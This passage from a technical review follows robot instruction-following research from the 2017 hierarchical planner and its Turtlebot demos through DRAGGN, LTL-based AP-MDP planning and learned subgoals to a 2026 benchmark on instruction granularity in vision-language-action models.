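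Inferring the level may still save time, because it determines where in the hierarchy planning starts. To measure that saving, the group would have had to run the same hierarchical planner twice on each goal, once from the inferred level and once from a fixed level.

### The Turtlebot demonstrations

Gopalan and colleagues also tried the planner on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, with two arms added for guiding a block. The robot worked in a 9-by-9-foot area with three rooms and one block. It moved forward about 0.1 feet at a time and turned about 0.15 radians, so its positions no longer fitted a grid. The researchers added a level at the bottom of the Cleanup World hierarchy that converted these movements into one-cell steps and quarter turns. They kept the rest of the hierarchy, including policies they had already computed.

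The planner sent the robot 20 commands per second. When someone took the block from the robot's arms and put it elsewhere, the robot went to the block's new position and pushed it to the goal. A fixed list of movements would have failed there. But a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the block, so the demonstration didn't test whether the robot could find them with its own sensors.

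Arumugam and colleagues then added speech input. An expert user gave commands ranging from "Go north" to "Take the block to the green room", Google's speech recognition software converted them to text, and Single-RNN passed a goal and a level to the planner. The group reports no perceptible delay after the conversion to text, but this excludes the time speech recognition took.

Neither paper reports the number of trials or the success rate for the physical robot. The demonstrations show that the parts can work together on real hardware, but not how often they do or how well the system would handle speech from someone who didn't already know which commands it understood. The one-second figure comes from simulation, although the press release reports it just after mentioning the physical robot.

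## Commands the 2017 system could not handle, and how later systems treat them

Single-RNN, the best of the 2017 language models, picks its answer from a fixed list of goals. If no training command asked for the block to go to the green room, that goal isn't on the list, and the model can't output it even if it was trained on many other commands about blocks and green rooms. For a home with 20 objects and 10 rooms, the training data would need examples of all 200 combinations. The system also had no way to represent a required order, such as "the red room, then the blue one", and it gave every sentence a single level of detail. Tellex's group worked on all three problems over the next two years.

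### New combinations of familiar words

In *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues (2017) split each interpretation into a callable unit, which gives the type of task, and a binding argument, which supplies the details. "Put the block in the green room" becomes `blockInRoom` with the argument `roomIsGreen`, and "Go up three spaces" becomes `goUp` with the argument 3. Their model, the Deep Recurrent Action/Goal Grounding Network (DRAGGN), has two callable units for goals, which go to a planner, and four for directions, which the robot carries out directly.

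DRAGGN turns "three down" into three steps down, wherever the robot is. This avoids the earlier problem with directions like "Go three down, four over, two up", whose goal label was right from only one starting position. But the robot then has no goal to replan towards if something goes wrong.

Given a command c, DRAGGN looks for the most probable unit u and argument a:

û, â = argmax_(u, a) Pr(u, a | c)

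The group built two versions. J-DRAGGN (joint) encodes the command once as a single vector, from which one small network picks the unit and another picks the argument. I-DRAGGN (independent) encodes the command twice, with separate recurrent networks, and treats the two choices as independent, so Pr(u, a | c) = Pr(u | c) · Pr(a | c). Both versions choose the unit first, then the most probable argument that is valid for that unit, which rules out outputs like `goUp roomIsGreen`.

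In the journal version, Arumugam and colleagues tested the models on ordinary held-out commands and on a zero-shot set, whose combinations of unit and argument never appeared in training. For example, the training data might include `goUp 3` and `goDown 4`, and the zero-shot set might include `goUp 4`.

| Model | Directions | Goals | Unseen directions | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-RNN | 95.7% | 84.4% | 0% | 0% |
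| J-DRAGGN | 96.3% | 84.5% | 21.1% | 2.4% |
| I-DRAGGN | 97.1% | 81.0% | 97.0% | 19.1% |

Single-RNN scored zero because its design left the right answers out of its possible outputs. J-DRAGGN represents both the unit and the argument in a single vector, which biases it towards pairs it has already seen. I-DRAGGN trains the network that picks the number separately from the one that picks the direction, so it can interpret "four" as 4 after any direction.

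I-DRAGGN does much worse on unseen goals, and its 19.1% accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to overlap in wording. "Go to the red room" and "Go from the red room to the blue room" share most of their words but need different arguments, whereas in "go up four" one word gives the unit and another gives the argument. The small number of goals may also have lowered accuracy. The data contained only ten combinations of task and room, so holding some out could leave a colour that appeared with only one type of task in training. The network that picks the task could then learn to predict that task from the colour word, which would give the wrong answer on the held-out combinations.

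None of the models could handle "Go up three steps, then down two steps, then left five steps". Experts split such commands into single instructions by hand, so although DRAGGN can combine a familiar task with a familiar argument, it can't work out where one instruction ends and the next begins.

### Commands that specify an order

Suppose a person says "go to the red room, then the blue room", and the robot is in a corridor between the two. It should turn towards the blue room if it has already visited the red one, and towards the red room otherwise. But the state includes only where things are now, so it is the same in both cases. The reward R(s, a, s′) for entering the blue room is therefore the same too, and the resulting policy sends the robot the same way. Researchers call such tasks non-Markovian, because success depends on the history as well as the current state.

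Karamcheti and colleagues give a different example, "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway", and say that no traditional reward function can represent it. The 2017 goals can't, because they give a reward of 1 for reaching the blue room by any route. But a reward function with a large penalty for entering the red hallway could. That penalty depends only on the current transition, so avoiding a place is easier to represent than doing things in a required order.

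Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). "Go to the red room, then the blue room" becomes:

F(red ∧ F blue)

This means that the robot is in the red room at some point and eventually reaches the blue room after that. The formula still lets the robot pass through the blue room on its way to the red one, as long as it returns to the blue room afterward. Forbidding that also requires ¬blue U red, which keeps the robot out of the blue room until it has been to the red one.

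The group's first translator from English to LTL appears in Gopalan's thesis. It is an encoder-decoder network: one recurrent network reads the command and another writes the formula symbol by symbol, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of formulas. Gopalan trained it on more than 700 sentences. In one demonstration, a two-armed Baxter robot repeatedly searched a table for a cube and dropped it into a bin, a task with no final state.

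*Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019), which Tellex coauthored, combined LTL with the AMDP hierarchy in a framework called the Abstract Product MDP, or AP-MDP. The framework converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine whose state q records how much of the task the robot has completed. For the red-then-blue command, one value of q means the robot still has to visit red, and another means it has visited red but still has to visit blue. Pairing q with the state of the world solves the memory problem because the reward can now depend on both.

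A planner could solve this combined problem directly, but the automaton multiplies an already large number of states. AP-MDP breaks it up instead:

1. It removes any automaton transitions that are impossible in the building, such as being in the green room and on the first floor when the green room is on the second.
2. It finds every path through the automaton from the start to completion, and treats each step along a path as a separate planning problem. Each problem has a goal condition, which moves the automaton forward, and a stay condition, which must hold until then.
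3. It solves each problem at the highest level of the hierarchy that can still represent both conditions.
4. It compares the resulting plans and keeps the one with the fewest actions.

The test buildings had three levels: landmarks that occupy one cell, rooms, and floors. If a command mentions only rooms and floors, AP-MDP can plan the route as a series of rooms or floors, then work out the one-cell moves for each part. If the command says to avoid a landmark on the way to a room, AP-MDP has to plan that whole stretch cell by cell, since a plan made of rooms can't guarantee that the robot avoids a particular cell. AP-MDP can also miss a shorter overall route because it plans the stretches in sequence, each from where the last one ended.

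### How well AP-MDP worked

In their abstract, Oh and colleagues report that AP-MDP is faster than a non-hierarchical method on over 95% of tasks, but that figure applies only to tasks that mention nothing smaller than a room. The researchers ran 100 random tasks in a small building of 72 cells and a large one of 3,600, and measured computing time, including the conversion to an automaton.

| Tasks on which AP-MDP was faster | Small building | Large building |
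|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, rooms and floors | 72 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Rooms and floors only | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The hierarchical method had a real advantage, which was larger in the larger building. But the non-hierarchical method was value iteration, which is less selective about which states it updates than the flat planner in the 2017 timing test, so this comparison probably favors the hierarchy more than the earlier one did.

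For the language half of the system, 120 Mechanical Turk workers wrote 810 commands for 27 formulas. The researchers expanded these to 6,185 commands for 343 formulas by swapping in other places, so much of the corpus repeats the same sentence patterns. They report that accuracy fell on formulas absent from training but give no figure. The translator also sometimes reversed a command when its clauses came in an unusual order. It could translate "until you go to landmark 1, always avoid the blue room" into a formula that sends the robot to the blue room and keeps it away from the landmark. A planner cannot detect such a mistake, because the wrong formula is also valid.

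The group also flew a small drone in a space 3 metres square, divided into two floors of nine virtual rooms each. The drone carried out four spoken commands, including "Avoid landmark two until you have been to the blue room". The translator got all four right, but four commands are too few to estimate its accuracy.

### Mixed levels and learned subgoals

One of the drone's commands was "Go to landmark three then go to the yellow room", which refers to both a single cell and a whole room. The 2017 system would have had to assign the whole sentence a single level of abstraction. AP-MDP can plan the first part over cells and the second over rooms, so it handles at least some mixed commands.

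AP-MDP doesn't handle the command that Arumugam and colleagues used to illustrate the 2017 system's limitation: "go to the kitchen and take a few steps to your left". The basic statements in AP-MDP's formulas are about being at a landmark, in a room or on a floor. "A few steps to your left" is not a fixed place, since it depends on where the robot enters the kitchen and which way it is facing. DRAGGN has a unit for moving left, but it needs a definite number of steps, and someone must split the sentence first. Each system therefore covers part of the command, and neither paper combines the two.

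Both also depend on levels that a person designed. Gopalan argues that hand-written abstractions are easy to supply for a small domain but impossible to supply for every task. The last project in his thesis therefore learns subgoals from demonstrations, each paired with a sentence describing it. The method has four stages:

1. A statistical model divides each demonstration into skills, such as going straight or turning left, by finding the points where the pattern of movement changes.
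2. A clustering algorithm groups the laser-scanner readings from the moments when each skill ended.
3. A classifier learns to recognise each group. Gopalan calls these classifiers symbols, and gives them names like "intersection" and "end of corridor".
4. An encoder-decoder network learns to translate commands into sequences of symbols, which a planner then reaches in turn.

Gopalan used 75 demonstrations and 913 descriptions with a Movo robot in an office building. The translator chose the right sequence 75.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In a building it had not seen, the robot followed all three commands he tried, including "go to the end of the corridor and take a right". A simulated version with only 26 demonstrations, each with one description, was right 52.8% of the time.

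The robot had a map of the new building and a model of its own movements, so it learned only what to aim for. The symbols also form a single layer, and the method does not group "intersection" and "end of corridor" into a larger unit like a floor. Gopalan calls the result "a proof of existence" and thinks a practical robot will need ready-made abstractions plus the ability to learn new ones when required. Oh and colleagues also leave learning the hierarchy to future work.

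### Vision-language-action models

Many current robot systems do not use a separate goal and planner. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that maps camera images v and an instruction l directly to movements. It is a policy π(a | v, l), which gives the probability of an action a given v and l. The model does not output the instruction's level of detail. Whether it can follow both "clean the shoes" and "pick up the rag" depends on what it learned from its training examples.

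Some of these models bring back a form of hierarchy. ThinkAct (2025), for example, reasons about the task and forms a plan before it produces movements. This resembles top-down planning, but the network learns how to divide the work, and nobody specifies rooms, doors or subgoals. The approach also lacks the explicit test of success that a reward function provides.

Most benchmarks give each task a single fixed instruction, so it is hard to tell how well such models cope with different levels of detail. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 20 household tasks in a simulated grid, and varies the instructions for the same task from single steps to broad goals. It takes the term "instruction granularity" from the 2017 paper by Tellex's group.

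For each task, the researchers wrote if-then rules, each usually covering one action, then merged neighbouring rules into coarser ones. For example, the rules for picking up a rag, soaking it and wiping a shoe become a single rule for cleaning a shoe. A template turns each rule into a sentence, such as an instruction to soak the dry rag in the agent's hand. At every step, a program with access to the simulator's state chooses the applicable rule and updates the instruction. Even an agent with coarse instructions therefore gets more help than a robot given only one instruction at the start.

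### Measuring the level of detail by width

The 2017 system's three levels came from its hierarchy of cells, doors and rooms. Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that would work across unrelated tasks. They argue that position in a hierarchy does not, because one task may break down naturally into five levels and another into two.

They use width, a concept from automated planning. A rule's width is the largest number of facts the agent must track at once while following it. Walking to the rag has width 1, because only the distance to the rag matters. Carrying the rag to the sink has width 2, because the agent must also keep hold of it. Cleaning a second shoe has width 4, because the agent must hold the rag, keep it wet, leave the first shoe clean and approach the second.

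The researchers compared width with three simpler measures, the numbers of words, objects and action verbs in an instruction. Only width correlated negatively with success no matter how many instructions the task contained. The relationship is weak, though. For the shortest tasks the correlation was −0.263, so width accounts for about 7% of the variation in success.

### Why coarse instructions can look easy

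Huang and colleagues divided each task's instructions into fine, medium and coarse, and trained separate models on each level. They tried three ways of generating actions. With all three, when the models were tested on the kind of instruction they had trained on, success was high for fine instructions, fell for medium ones and rose again for coarse ones. If coarser instructions were simply harder to follow, success should have kept falling.

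Their explanation is that models trained on coarse instructions learn to ignore much of the language. If a picture shows a rag, a sink and some dirty shoes, a model can often guess the task without reading "clean the shoes". A separate network that predicted instructions from pictures did best on coarse instructions and worst on fine ones. Removing the instruction lowered the fine-trained model's success rate by 36.3 percentage points, but the coarse-trained model's by only 20.0. With just a statement of the goal, the coarse-trained model succeeded 15.6% of the time, barely more than its 12.8% with no language.

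These tests are good evidence that coarse training weakens the models' use of language, but it is less certain that this weakening causes the whole upturn in the curve. When the researchers measured the models' attention to words and to images, the models that generate several actions in parallel showed no consistent shift towards images, although their success followed the same U shape.

Training on a mixture helped considerably:

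| Training instructions | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 34.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Medium only | 12.2% | 22.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Coarse only | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 22.9% |
| Equal mixture | 42.7% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 28.6% |
| Mixture, mostly fine | 50.2% | 53.3% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Mixture, mostly medium | 44.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 29.5% |
| Mixture, mostly coarse | 55.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 37.1% |

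The mixed models all beat every single-level model at all four widths, and they also relied more on the instructions. Huang and colleagues recommend the mostly fine mixture as the best compromise between success and attention to language, although the mostly coarse mixture did slightly better on success alone at three of the four widths.

### Two transfer results that seem to conflict

In these results, a model trained only on coarse instructions still succeeds 26.3% of the time on fine ones at width 0, while a model trained only on fine instructions almost always fails at width 3. The 2017 cross-level table seems to show the opposite for coarse training, because Single-RNN trained on L2 commands failed on most L0 commands.

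The two experiments measure different abilities. Single-RNN received no images and took no actions, so it could identify the correct goal only by interpreting the words. An L2 model trained on commands like "go to the green room" had no basis for interpreting "three down, four over". Huang's models received images of the room, and they were counted as successful whenever they completed the task, whether or not they had used the instruction. Coarse training had taught them to rely mainly on the image, so changes in wording affected them less.

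"Fine" also means something different in each study. Many of the L0 commands from 2017 were directions that mention neither the room nor the object, while Huang's fine instructions name the rag, the sink and the shoes, and change as the work progresses. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that coarse training now teaches a robot to understand detailed commands. Testing that would require tasks in which the same scene calls for different actions depending on what the person says.
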